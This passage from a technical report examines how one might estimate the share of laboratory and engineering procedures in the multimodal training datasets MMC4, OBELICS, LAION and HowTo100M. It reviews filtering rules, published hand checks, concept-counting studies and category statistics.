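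*Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA on artificial collections generated from ten known topics, and found that a model can keep returning similar topics without recovering the true ones. A common quality score, which rewards topics whose top words often occur together, tended to favour models with too few topics when the true ones overlapped, because a broad group of related words scores well. Chemistry shares many words with physics, cookery and environmental news, so it is a likely candidate for merging. Neither the MMC4 nor the OBELICS paper reports repeated runs, and a second 200-topic model of OBELICS might not produce the same topic or the same 0.35%.

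### Where the pages come from

Lists of the largest websites give another proxy. In MMC4, the academic publisher Springer ranks second, just behind the BBC, with 0.0993% of documents, or about 100,000. A site of wiring diagrams ranks eleventh, with 0.0429%, or about 43,000. WikiHow, which publishes illustrated instructions for everyday tasks, hosts 0.11% of the images, or about 630,000.

A site's name is weak evidence of what its pages contain. A Springer page may show only an abstract and a journal cover, and a wiring diagram may come with no explanation. The lists of largest sites also cover very little of either collection. MMC4's documents come from 6.0 million domains, half of which supply no more than two documents each. Its 50 largest sites hold less than 2% of the documents, and the 100 largest sites in OBELICS hold about 5%. Most of those 100 are news sites, led by the Daily Mail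 with 434,498 documents. The only academic publisher among them is Project MUSE, which specialises in the humanities and social sciences.

Ranking websites by number of documents can miss one that supplies a lot of text, as patents show. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other website to C4, the text collection on which MMC4 is built, yet its roughly 90,000 documents are only 0.025% of C4. Patents are a likely source of technical procedures because they often describe in detail how to make something. More than a tenth of those in C4 come from patent offices that require a language other than English, so many of these are probably machine translations. Some older patents are scans whose text was converted by software and contains errors. Google's patent site is not among the 50 largest in MMC4.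 Some of its pages may have dropped out for lack of usable images, but at 0.025% of documents it would have been near the bottom of the list anyway.

Zhu and colleagues also released MMC4-core, a stricter selection of 7.3 million documents. Each has 4 to 40 sentences and 2 to 15 images, and at least three quarters of the images must match their sentences well by CLIP score. Neither Springer nor the wiring-diagram site is among its 50 largest sites, so Springer's share must have fallen below 0.032%, less than a third of its share in the full collection. It isn't clear which of the rules caused this. A developer who trains on MMC4-core can't assume that a share measured on the full collection still applies.

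### What the filters remove

The OBELICS team started with 41.2 billion documents from 25 crawls and kept about one in 290. Many of the rest were duplicates or not in English. C4 kept 365 million of 1.1 billion English pages, and MMC4 kept the 101.2 million of those with usable images. Researchers have measured how a few of these filters, or similar ones, affect different subjects, but none have measured the effect on procedures.

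MMC4 inherits C4's blocked-word list, which is meant to exclude sexual and offensive text. The filter removes any document that contains even one listed word. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this filter and found that it cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. They sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the documents were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered science, medicine and health.

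The list includes "sex", so a page on sorting fruit flies by sex for a genetics lesson would be excluded. The filter also removes long documents more often, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. By the figures above, the excluded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A complete procedure with background and explanation is probably longer than the average web page, so the list may remove such pages more often than short ones, but Dodge and colleagues did not test this. OBELICS has a milder rule, which allows flagged words to make up at most 1% of a paragraph or document. One flagged word removes a paragraph of under 100 words but usually leaves the rest of the page.

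OBELICS also favours text that resembles Wikipedia. One filter is a classifier trained to separate ordinary web pages from those of sources such as Wikipedia. A later filter removes paragraphs and documents with a perplexity above 1,500, as measured by a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point in a text.

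In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested similar filters on other Common Crawl pages. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify each site's subject, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Keeping only the tenth of pages closest to Wikipedia by perplexity doubled the share from sites about research and universities, from 2.1% to 4.2%. Removing only the worst tenth discarded 21% of the pages from sites about equipment and production. A classifier much like the one in OBELICS also favoured research, and its worst-scoring tenth included 18% of the pages from cleaning and repair businesses.

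If the filters in OBELICS work the same way, they raise the share of university pages and lower the share of trade and machinery pages. They would then be more likely to keep a titration method than instructions for replacing a pump bearing. Lucy and colleagues also read some pages from the subjects that filtering reduced most, and found lists of product names and specifications whose original content may have been mainly visual. This matters especially for an illustrated collection, because a text filter can discard a page whose useful content is in its pictures.

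MMC4's CLIP threshold of 0.15 may remove more pictures from instructional pages, but the evidence for this is less direct. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, CLIP's best-scoring match in a document was correct 95.7% of the time for ordinary photo captions, but only 57.6% for do-it-yourself instructions. The threshold's effect on instructional pages is inferred from this difference. It may be small, because the remaining images have an average score of 0.24 and a cut-off of 0.15 probably removes only clear mismatches. Pictures placed beside the wrong step are likely to be a bigger problem.

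OBELICS could damage procedures most by deleting every list item from a page's code before extracting the text. It deletes list items because they often hold navigation menus, and it also deletes every table because tables are hard to turn into running text. Web authors normally write numbered steps as list items, so a method in that format could lose all its steps, and any photographs inside them, while keeping its introduction and final photograph. The same clean-up removes superscript formatting, so 10³ becomes 103.

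Other rules could also remove procedures or parts of them. The effects in this table are all inferences from the published rules:

| Rule | Collection | What it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Documents over 2,000 words | OBELICS | Long protocols and whole scientific papers |
| Paragraphs under 4 words | OBELICS | Short steps such as "Rinse the burette." |
| Paragraphs with under 30% stop words (very common words such as "the" and "with") | OBELICS | Terse notes such as "rinse burette, fill with alkali, record volume" |
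| Paragraphs with over 30% special characters | OBELICS | Equations and rows of measurements |
| Paragraphs with over 20% uncommon words | OBELICS | Lists of rare compounds or part numbers |
| Paragraphs repeated three or more times on one site | OBELICS | Standard steps and safety notes |
| Documents with over 30 images | OBELICS | Building guides with a photograph for every step |
| Lines without closing punctuation | MMC4, through C4 | Steps and quantities set out as a list |
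| Documents under five sentences | MMC4, through C4 | Diagrams with a brief explanation |
| Images more than twice as long as they are wide | Both | Long flow charts |

The rule on uncommon words counts a word as common if it occurs at least twice in a set of 10 million web documents, so "titration" and "burette" would almost certainly pass. MMC4 also shrinks large images to 800 pixels on the longer side. At that size, a line of 12-point type on a scanned A4 sheet is about 11 pixels high, so small print and subscripts may be hard to read.

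Some of these effects raise the share of technical procedure and others lower it, and nobody knows whether it ends up higher or lower than on the web as a whole. Finding out would be fairly easy for OBELICS, because the team published its code. Someone could run a few hundred web pages with known procedures through the filters and count how many come out complete.

### What the hand checks covered

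People have read samples from both collections, but not to look for laboratory or technical procedures. The OBELICS team inspected 250 documents, focusing on how the images relate to the text. In 90% of the documents, all the images clearly related to the text. Photographs appeared in 80% of the documents, drawings or other graphics in 29%, and images containing at least one written word in 30%. The team also recorded faces, watermarks, logos, pornography, personal information, and spam or foreign-language text that the filters had missed. They did not record the documents' subjects or whether any gave instructions.

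The 5% of documents with slides, tables or scans come to only 12 or 13 pages. These are the pages where an image might contain a whole method, so it would be useful to know what they were about.

Zhu and colleagues checked 200 MMC4 documents containing 836 images. They judged how well the images fitted their sentences and found that 87.7% of the images related to the document's topic. They also counted faces (28.3%), watermarks (1.6%), logos (3.9%), advertisements (3.2%) and duplicates (0.7%), but did not check for laboratory equipment, diagrams or steps. Both a burette beside a paragraph about burettes and a hotel pool beside a paragraph about the hotel would have counted as relevant images.

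Rereading the same documents with a definition of technical procedure would take about a day, but the samples are too small to give a precise estimate. If the true share were 0.35%, the 250 OBELICS documents would contain about one procedure on average, and the 200 MMC4 documents would have a roughly even chance of containing none. Even if the MMC4 sample contained none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share at 1.5%, or about 1.5 million documents.

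The topic models would be more useful for choosing which documents to read. An auditor could train a 200-topic model, score every document by its share of the technical topics, and use the scores to draw a two-stage sample. The sample of unflagged documents would have to include many pages from topics such as "Education" and "Dimensions and Positioning", whose names don't suggest laboratory or engineering work. The OBELICS team has already published an interactive map of 11 million documents grouped by topic, which would be enough for a pilot.

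## LAION: audits of image-caption pairs

LAION, a nonprofit based in Germany, publishes the best-known open collections of image-caption pairs. There seems to be no published audit of their laboratory, chemistry or engineering content. Researchers have audited the collections for hateful text, illegal images and the people in the pictures, and have counted how often particular objects appear. They report almost no figures for technical material, but several of their methods would suit a direct audit.

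### What LAION stores

LAION-400M came out in 2021 with about 414 million pairs, and LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion. The teams built both as described earlier, but LAION-400M had a slightly stricter CLIP cut-off of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for English pairs in LAION-5B.

LAION-5B consists of 2.32 billion pairs with English text, 2.26 billion with text in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. Schuhmann and colleagues sampled the unidentified captions and found that they often named products or places. A caption such as "NaCl 0.9%" or a pump's part number could easily fall into this group too, and an audit of only the English pairs would miss it.

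*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that each entry has an identifier, a licence field and a tag for sexual content, besides the link, caption, dimensions and CLIP score. LAION-5B adds a watermark score. No field records the subject, and the dataset doesn't include the rest of the web page, so an auditor has to work out the subject from the caption, the link or the image.

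### What one pair can show

Most pairs on technical subjects probably show equipment or, less often, a diagram. Only a picture of written instructions is likely to contain a complete procedure, and a model may not be able to read it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's images as resized to 256 by 256 pixels. At that size, a line of 12-point type on a scanned A4 page is less than four pixels high, so a model could learn what a page of instructions looks like without learning the procedure. Legible pages are more likely in a high-resolution subset of 170 million images that LAION compiled from LAION-5B.

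A long caption wouldn't help much either. CLIP models normally process at most 77 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so most of a method pasted into the alt-text would go unused.

Some evidence suggests that pages of instructions get into these collections. In their study of DataComp, Hong and colleagues found that Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for teaching materials, was among the 20 large websites whose images passed the CLIP filter most often. Many of these images were worksheets. The filter may therefore readily keep scanned worksheets that have descriptive titles, as products for sale usually do. In *Into the LAION's Den*, a revised version of their audit, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) also mention coming across an overwhelming number of screenshots. They lacked the resources to estimate the share, and nobody seems to have checked how many of the screenshots contain instructions.

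### Sampling captions

Birhane and colleagues tested whether hateful text becomes more common as a dataset grows. They drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the 32 files of LAION-400M and each of the 128 files of English LAION-5B, which gave samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. A language classifier scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and they counted a caption if any score was above 0.5.

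Birhane and colleagues used a classifier that flagged 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M (Wilson interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in English LAION-5B (0.341% to 0.347%). The intervals are narrow because the samples are large, but they cover only sampling error. The study does not correct for the classifier's mistakes, and a false-positive rate of 0.3% would account for every flag in LAION-400M. The difference of 0.046 percentage points between the two collections could also arise if the classifier raised slightly more false alarms on the newer captions. Birhane and colleagues mention LAION-5B's looser CLIP cut-off as another possible cause.

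The comparison is still a reason to be careful about applying one collection's share to another. Applying the upper limit on the share in LAION-400M to English LAION-5B gives at most 7.1 million such captions, but the estimate from the sample of English LAION-5B itself was 7.9 million or more.

In LAION-400M, the hateful share ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% across the 32 files, about the spread that chance alone would produce in samples of 100,000. The files therefore look like random subsets of the collection, so an auditor with little storage could probably work from one or two of them.

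This design would transfer easily to laboratory content with a different classifier, but it would mostly count captions that mention laboratory work. The caption "vinegar titration" identifies the subject, but the picture could show a burette, a diagram or a full method sheet. Text and image also differed in the hate audit, where 0.24% of the pairs whose pictures LAION's own classifier rated as safe had captions that were probably hateful.

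Birhane and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 30% of the English pairs in LAION-5B, about 700 million, are duplicates. If hundreds of shops use the same photograph of a burette, it could be counted hundreds of times, so it would be best for an auditor to report the share both with and without duplicates.

### Matching known images

In 2023 the researcher David Thiel searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse and found thousands, as Hong and colleagues recount. Thiel relied partly on hashes, short codes calculated from an image. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so a program can compare it with child-protection organisations' hashes of known illegal images without anyone having to look at the pictures. The result is a lower limit, because the program can't recognise an illegal image that is not on a list.

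LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched such lists. The removed links made up about one pair in 2.5 million. Matching can find content this rare, whereas a random sample of a million pairs would probably have contained none of it.

It would be much less useful for laboratory content, because no list exists of images that show technical procedures. A researcher could make a small one from the figures and method sheets in openly licensed textbooks and count how many appear in LAION. The count could show whether complete pages of instructions pass the filters, but it would not estimate prevalence.

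### Labelling every image

Girrbach and colleagues labelled all the LAION-400M images they could download. They first ran an object detector, a program that draws a box around each person it recognises, and got 276.8 million boxes. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. After discarding boxes too small to judge, the team had 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images, or about 29% of those downloaded.

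To label perceived gender, they had three vision-language models classify 3 million of the boxes. They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller, faster classifier. This classifier then labelled the whole collection. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but on only 95% and 90% of images from two outside datasets. The held-back boxes were probably easier, because the team had mostly selected boxes on which the models agreed.

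The same steps could produce a detector for glassware, microscopes or machine tools, which would measure the display level of content across a whole collection. But its mistakes would matter more, because glassware is probably much rarer than people are. Reviewers would have to check samples of both the images it marked and the images it didn't, as in a two-stage audit.

Judging whether an image explains any steps would be even harder. When the team used a similar method to label perceived race and ethnicity, two human annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.654), and the classifier agreed with them about as well (0.638). If people can't agree on what counts as a complete procedure, a classifier trained on their labels won't resolve the disagreement.

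Girrbach and colleagues also used a vision-language model to describe each person's clothing and surroundings, and released the roughly 200 million descriptions. Searching them for lab coats and workbenches would be an easy way to estimate how many images show someone in a laboratory or workshop. The count would include actors and pharmacy advertisements, and would miss equipment photographed on its own.

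### What the CLIP filter changes

All these audits start from the pairs that survived CLIP filtering. Hong and colleagues studied the filter itself, using 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered pool behind DataComp. They kept the best-scoring 30% and calculated a pass rate for each group of pairs, meaning the share of the group that survived. The pass rate determines how the filter changes a group's share of the collection:

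share after filtering = share before filtering × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)

English captions made up 35.5% of the raw pairs, and 48% of them passed the filter. With an overall pass rate of 30%, they would make up about 57% of the filtered pairs (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30).

An auditor could apply the formula to technical procedures after labelling a sample of raw pairs. If technical pairs also passed 48% of the time, a share of 0.3% in the raw pool would become 0.48% in the filtered collection. If they passed only 15% of the time, the share would fall to 0.15%. CommonPool suits this test better than LAION-5B because its developers published the pairs without CLIP filtering.

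Hong and colleagues also used a commercial service to sort 100,000 of the source websites by category. Education was among the five most common categories in the raw pool. The service also has a science category, so the same approach could give a quick proxy for technical content.

However, an estimate based on website category could be far too high. In the same study, the team read the captions of 4,104 pairs from websites in categories such as pornography and violence, and found only 211 (about 5%) sexually explicit. The team chose not to view the pictures, so some of the other pairs may have included explicit ones. Pairs from science websites would need a similar check.

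### Counting concepts

In concept counting, researchers estimate how many pairs contain a particular thing, such as a tiger or a hammer. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this from captions alone in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*. They asked a language model for other names for each concept and searched the captions for all of them. They then used a second language model to remove matches where the word meant something else, such as "tiger shark" in a search for tigers.

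Working from text makes the method very fast. The captions of LAION-400M take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the whole dataset with its images. Searching the English captions of LAION-5B for 1,000 concepts took five hours.

Both language-model steps would matter for laboratory terms. "Flask", "retort" and "bench" all have everyday meanings. The choice of name can also change a count. For example, "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine". A search for "conical flask" that omitted "Erlenmeyer flask", the usual American name, could miss most of the pairs.

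Parashar and colleagues adjusted their definitions until more than 85% of the matches for each concept were correct in a small test set. They could not measure how many true cases the search missed, and they acknowledge that it overlooks anything visible in a picture but absent from its caption.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched both captions and images for 4,029 concepts from the datasets that researchers use to test image models. For a two-word concept, their caption search accepts any caption that contains both words, in any position, so "black lab in a winter coat" would count as a match for "lab coat". An image-tagging model records which concepts are visible in each image. The final count includes only pairs in which both the caption and the image match, which should exclude a picture of a dog in a winter coat.

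More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. Udandarao and colleagues listed 290 of the rarest in LAION-400M, and half of these had fewer than about 100 matching pairs. No concept on the list has more than 9,489 pairs, and the list includes ladles. If the counts were right, at most one pair in 43,000 would show a ladle, which seems very low for an ordinary kitchen tool sold all over the web. The count probably misses many pairs because it requires both a match in the caption and a confident tag for the picture.

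Their tests of trained models support the same conclusion. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly identified 47% of examples of concepts with a count of zero, and 46% for concepts with a count between one and ten. The model may have learned the zero-count concepts from pairs that the count missed, or guessed them from similar concepts. A count of zero for burettes would therefore be poor evidence that the collection contains none.

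These studies offer very little on laboratory and engineering concepts. Udandarao and colleagues give "lab coat" as an example of a concept that occurs more than 10,000 times in two smaller caption datasets, but they give no exact count. Both studies cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These include beakers, Petri dishes and oscilloscopes, but neither paper appears to print their counts. Udandarao and colleagues have released their data, so someone could look up the counts fairly quickly. The counts would indicate only how often the equipment is visible, not whether anyone explains how to use it.

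MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce the training data of the original CLIP model, provides counts for a much longer list of terms. Its developers started from 500,000 words and phrases and collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. According to Parashar and colleagues, the average was about 1,200, and more than half of the phrases had fewer than 50. There don't seem to be any published totals for laboratory or engineering phrases. Such totals could overstate how common these subjects are on the web, because the cap removes many pairs for common words and none for rare ones, which raises the share of rare subjects in the dataset.

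### When caption and picture disagree

Udandarao and colleagues also used their counts to find mismatched pairs, which they defined as pairs whose caption and picture shared none of the 4,029 concepts. To check the results, they reviewed 200 random pairs from each collection by hand, marking a pair as mismatched if the caption was irrelevant to the picture.

| Collection | No concept in common | Mismatched in hand check |
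|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not reported |
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |

The rate for LAION-400M means about 22 million pairs. The hand check covered only 200 pairs, so the 95% range around its 7% is about 4% to 11%, and the results of the two methods are consistent. LAION-400M probably does better than the rest because of its strict CLIP filter. The pictures in YFCC-15M come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people often describe the occasion instead of what the picture shows.

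These figures probably understate the problem for technical material, because an image and its caption count as a match if they share at least one concept. A photograph of a teacher filling a burette, captioned "our new chemistry teacher", would count as a good pair, but a caption search for "burette" or "titration" would miss it. The search could also count a picture of a textbook cover as showing the experiment because its caption mentions titration. An audit of LAION should therefore have people look at the pictures, or at least a sample of them.

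### Dead links and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION stores only the images' URLs, so examining the images becomes harder every year as links break. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, about a year after its release, they recovered 90.7% of the pairs. The recoverable share is presumably lower now.

Even a loss of 9.3% makes the share of rare content seriously hard to measure. If 0.3% of the recovered images showed laboratory equipment, the share in the full collection could in theory range from 0.27%, if none of the lost images did, to 9.6%, if all of them did. The true share is almost certainly much closer to the lower end. An auditor can narrow the range using the captions, which remain available when the images are lost. If technical words are as common in the captions of dead links as in those of live ones, the loss probably hasn't changed the share much.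 If they are more common among the dead links, for example because school websites close more often than shop websites, the auditor can give more weight to the surviving pairs with technical captions.

LAION-5B has been withdrawn. Hong and colleagues note that other withdrawn datasets have stayed in circulation, and old copies of LAION-5B may have too, but anyone who downloads images from one risks obtaining illegal material. Re-LAION-5B is safer for a new audit. It has roughly 300 million fewer pairs, so a share measured on it would not exactly repeat one measured on LAION-5B.

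A live link can also lead to a different picture from the one LAION's software originally scored, so two teams that label the same entries a year apart may get different results without either making a mistake. To make an audit repeatable, the auditor would have to publish the identifiers of the sampled pairs, the download date, and a hash of each image, so that a later team could tell which pictures had changed.

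## HowTo100M: instructional videos chosen from WikiHow tasks

HowTo100M contains 1.22 million narrated YouTube videos, about 15 years of footage, all found by searching for practical tasks. It should therefore hold much more step-by-step instruction than a collection of captioned photographs such as LAION. Most of it is about cooking, housework and crafts. No one seems to have directly audited its laboratory or engineering content, but Miech and colleagues published the size of every category and subcategory, which provides an unusually detailed proxy.

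### From WikiHow articles to YouTube videos

WikiHow had about 120,000 articles when the team chose its tasks. The team kept 12 main categories in which people mostly handle physical things and left out others, such as Relationships. A semi-automatic filter then kept titles whose main verb was a physical action, such as "make", "build" or "change", and dropped those with verbs such as "be", "accept" or "feel". This left 23,611 tasks, about a fifth of the articles.

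The verb filter works fairly well for finding procedures. An article called "Make a Red Cabbage Indicator" would pass, and one called "Understand Acids and Bases" probably would not (both titles are invented). But the filter might also remove "Determine the Acidity of Vinegar", which describes a titration, because "determine" is not obviously a physical action. The paper gives only a few example verbs, so it isn't clear how many laboratory tasks the filter removed.

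For each task, the team then considered the first 200 results of its "how to" search on YouTube. This step probably excluded most professional laboratory work, because WikiHow's articles are for the general public. A video on aligning a spectrometer could enter the dataset only if WikiHow had a similar task or the video appeared in the results for another task.

Four more rules decided which of the results to keep. The effects in this table are inferences from the rules:

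| Rule | Technical videos that can enter | Technical videos that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| English subtitles, including automatic and machine-translated ones | Repair guides in other languages, with translated subtitles | Videos for which YouTube offers no English subtitles |
| At least 100 views | Popular experiments and repairs | A teacher's recording for one class |
| At least 100 words | Demonstrations with a spoken explanation | Machining or assembly filmed without speech |
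| At most 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) | Short school experiments | Full lectures and long practical classes |

The time limit probably matters most for university material, since a standard 50-minute lecture fails it. HowTo100M's videos last 6.5 minutes on average.

The searches could have returned up to 4.7 million videos, 200 for each of 23,611 tasks. The final collection has about a quarter of that number because some videos broke one of the rules, some turned up under several tasks, and some searches had fewer than 200 results. The team removed duplicates by YouTube identifier, so a video uploaded twice may still count twice.

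On the project's website, Miech and colleagues warn that the activities in the dataset may not represent society. The share of HowTo100M videos on a given topic mostly reflects which tasks WikiHow's writers chose to cover, so it would be a poor estimate for YouTube as a whole.

### The twelve categories

| Category | Tasks | Videos | Share of videos | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Entertaining | 11,504 | 497,000 | 40.7% | 54.4 million |
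| Home and Garden | 5,068 | 270,000 | 22.1% | 29.5 million |
| Hobbies and Crafts | 4,273 | 251,000 | 20.6% | 29.8 million |
| Cars & Other Vehicles | 810 | 68,000 | 5.6% | 7.8 million |
| Pets and Animals | 552 | 31,000 | 2.5% | 3.5 million |
| Holidays and Traditions | 411 | 27,000 | 2.2% | 3.0 million |
| Personal Care and Style | 181 | 16,000 | 1.3% | 1.6 million |
| Sports and Fitness | 205 | 16,000 | 1.3% | 2.0 million |
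| Health | 172 | 15,000 | 1.2% | 1.7 million |
| Education and Communications | 239 | 15,000 | 1.2% | 1.6 million |
| Arts and Entertainment | 138 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.2 million |
| Computers and Electronics | 58 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.6 million |
| Total | 23,611 | 1.22 million | 100% | 136.6 million |

The three largest categories hold 83% of the videos. The two with the most technical-sounding names, "Education and Communications" and "Computers and Electronics", together hold 1.6%. Counting clips instead of videos would change these shares little, because most categories have close to the average of 110 clips per video.

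Recipes are easy to mistake for laboratory methods, so the dominance of food is a problem for automatic counting. Water, oil and sugar are among the most frequent nouns in the narration. A classifier that mislabeled 1% of cooking videos as laboratory work would flag about 5,000 of them, as many as the entire Computers and Electronics category contains.

### Looking for science in the subcategories

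The paper's supplement divides the 12 categories into 129 subcategories. None has a name that refers to chemistry, physics, biology or laboratories. Education and Communications consists mainly of Subjects (89 tasks and 616,000 clips), Writing (94 tasks and 572,000 clips) and Speaking (53 tasks and 408,000 clips). School science most likely belongs under Subjects. If Subjects has the category's average number of clips per video, it holds about 5,700 videos, or about 0.5% of the collection, and these presumably cover other school subjects too.

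Even 0.5% may be far too high for science. *yt titles transcripts clean*, a table of video transcripts on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, appears to come from HowTo100M and lists each video's category and task. Six of its first 42 rows are under Subjects, and none is a science experiment. Their tasks include making borscht, Swiss steak and a watermelon drink. This is weak evidence, because the rows are not a random sample and the table has 18 main categories instead of 12, so someone may have changed the labels. But it is a good reason to read some titles before treating Subjects as a count of science videos.

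Engineering procedures are much easier to find. People who repair cars, wire lamps or cut wood joints measure parts, choose tools, assemble things in order and test the result, much as someone replacing a pump bearing does. Lucy and colleagues found that text filters similar to those in OBELICS tend to discard pages about repair and machinery, whereas HowTo100M deliberately searched for such tasks.

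The total depends on how far the definition of engineering stretches. This table starts with Subjects and adds other groups from the figures that Miech and colleagues give for clips:

| Group added | Clips | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 616,000 | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Optical Devices and Amateur Radio | 96,000 | 0.07% | 0.52% |
| Computers and Electronics (whole category) | 560,000 | 0.41% | 0.93% |
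| Tools and Woodworking | 2.7 million | 1.99% | 2.9% |
| Outdoor Building | 1.6 million | 1.19% | 4.1% |
| Cars & Other Vehicles (whole category) | 7.8 million | 5.71% | 9.8% |
| Home Repairs | 8.7 million | 6.39% | 16.2% |
| Crafts | 20.7 million | 15.13% | 31.3% |

Crafts is the row that least clearly counts as practical engineering. Of its 3,135 tasks, those in the Hugging Face table range from origami to printing T-shirts with a stencil. Without Crafts the total is 16.2%, which is still a generous estimate, because Home Repairs and Cars may include jobs such as painting a wall or waxing a bonnet. But even if only a third of the clips in those two groups show mechanical, electrical or plumbing work, that third alone makes up 4% of the collection. Practical engineering is therefore probably many times as common in HowTo100M as laboratory science.

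### When the search finds the wrong video

A category records what the team searched for, and YouTube's results do not always match the search. Miech and colleagues expected lower-ranked results to match less well. Only 104,000 videos ranked in the top 10 for a task, and 648,000 ranked in the top 80. The remaining 47% of the collection ranked between 81 and 200.

Some videos in the Hugging Face table clearly don't match their task or category. Two videos about black holes appear under the task "Fabricate Small Diameter Holes", one in Tricks and Pranks and the other in Collecting. A lesson on Photoshop's "content-aware scale" tool is in the Health category, under "Use a Scale". A review of game controllers is among the recipes, under a task for baking controller-shaped cookies.

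Science videos can therefore appear in any category, and the share for Subjects is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The black hole videos explain physics without teaching a procedure, so they would count only as mentions. An auditor should still sample videos from every category, including Food and Entertaining, where even one laboratory video in 200 would add up to about 2,500.

### The hand checks

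Miech and colleagues classified 100 random videos by type to find out whether "how to" searches mostly return instruction. They judged 71 to be instructional, 12 to be vlogs, and 7 to be product reviews or advertisements. The Wilson interval for the instructional share is 61% to 79%, or about 750,000 to 960,000 videos in the full dataset. The team kept the non-instructional videos because their pictures and speech could still be useful for training.

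This result lowers every category's share when counting procedures. It would reduce the 16.2% in the table of technical groups to about 11.5%. The true reduction probably varies by subject and may be larger for electronics, where product reviews are common. A sample of 100 is too small to measure this variation, since it would include only about one video from Education and Communications and quite possibly none from Computers and Electronics.

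In the team's check of 400 clips, 51% showed something the narrator named, with an interval of 46% to 56%. This low rate affects equipment counts made by searching the subtitles. If a search found 1,000 clips in which someone says "burette", about 510 would show something the narrator named at the same rate, but that could be the flask or the table, so the number showing a burette is probably lower. The search would also miss every clip in which a teacher uses a burette without naming it, and every clip where the automatic subtitles turned "burette" into "beret".

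In *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022) tried to match each sentence of narration in 80 HowTo100M videos, 10 hours in total, to the moment that showed its content. Only 30% of the sentences matched anything visible in the video, and only 15% were spoken at about the time their content appeared. The 30% is lower than the earlier 51% probably because a whole sentence had to correspond to the picture, whereas Miech and colleagues accepted a single visible object. Because the sentences come from only 80 videos, the percentages are less precise than the number of sentences would suggest.

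Poor timing does less harm to the two higher levels of content, partial steps and complete procedures. If a teacher explains a titration while facing the camera, the transcript still preserves the explanation. However, Han and colleagues note that presenters often describe their actions in a different order from the one in which they perform them. An auditor who reads only the transcript might find all the right steps in the wrong order and reject a video that shows them correctly.

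To decide whether a video is complete, the auditor needs to judge whether the method it shows would work. Comparing the video with the steps in its WikiHow article could be misleading, because a cook or mechanic may use a good method that differs from WikiHow's. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) gives an example in which the WikiHow steps were very generic and often did not match what the person in the video was doing.

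### Action100M

A newer set of labels avoids some of the problems with narration. In *Action100M*, Chen, Kasarla and colleagues (2026) used AI models to describe the actions visible in 1,199,096 HowTo100M videos, about 98% of the original collection.

The labelling had three stages. First, a program started from single frames or very short stretches of each video and repeatedly joined the neighbouring pieces that looked most alike into longer segments, up to the whole video. Next, one vision-language model described each of the shortest pieces from a single frame, and another described each longer segment from 32 frames spread across it. Finally, a language model combined the descriptions and wrote five texts for each segment: a short and a detailed description of the action, a short and a detailed caption, and a note of who performs the action. The work took about 1.6 million hours of processor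 time, so few auditors would have the resources to repeat it.

The result is 147 million labelled segments. Chen and colleagues list the most frequent words and phrases, which again point to kitchens and hobbies. "Add", "stir", "demonstrate" and "speak to camera" are common in the action labels, and "recipe", "cake" and "DIY" are common in the video titles. Chen and colleagues also grouped the actions into 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clusters of similar meaning, but do not report how many clusters or segments involve laboratory or engineering work.

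Someone with the labels could produce such a figure with fairly little effort. Most of the short action labels are repeats, leaving about 12.9 million different ones by the paper's figures, and a language model could sort these by subject from the text alone. However, they average only three words, and a label like "pour liquid" could describe a titration or making salad dressing. The detailed actions average 28 words and the detailed captions 95, so they would be a better starting point.

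Counting segments would also give a misleading share, because the same moment in a titration video can belong to a two-second segment, a twenty-second segment and one that covers the whole lesson. According to the paper, 64% of the segments last no more than three seconds, but the team discarded segments under four seconds before writing the action labels. The paper does not explain how these two statements fit together. Counting whole-video descriptions avoids both problems, because each video has only one.

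The labels best suit the display level. Chen and colleagues instructed the language model to describe only what is visible and omit what people say. If a teacher states the alkali's concentration aloud but never writes it down, the label should not include it, and a complete titration lesson would look incomplete. Captions can include quantities, such as the oven temperature in the paper's main example, a video about almond butter. But the model that described the longer segments received frames of only 320 by 320 pixels, at which the scale on a burette would be hard to read.

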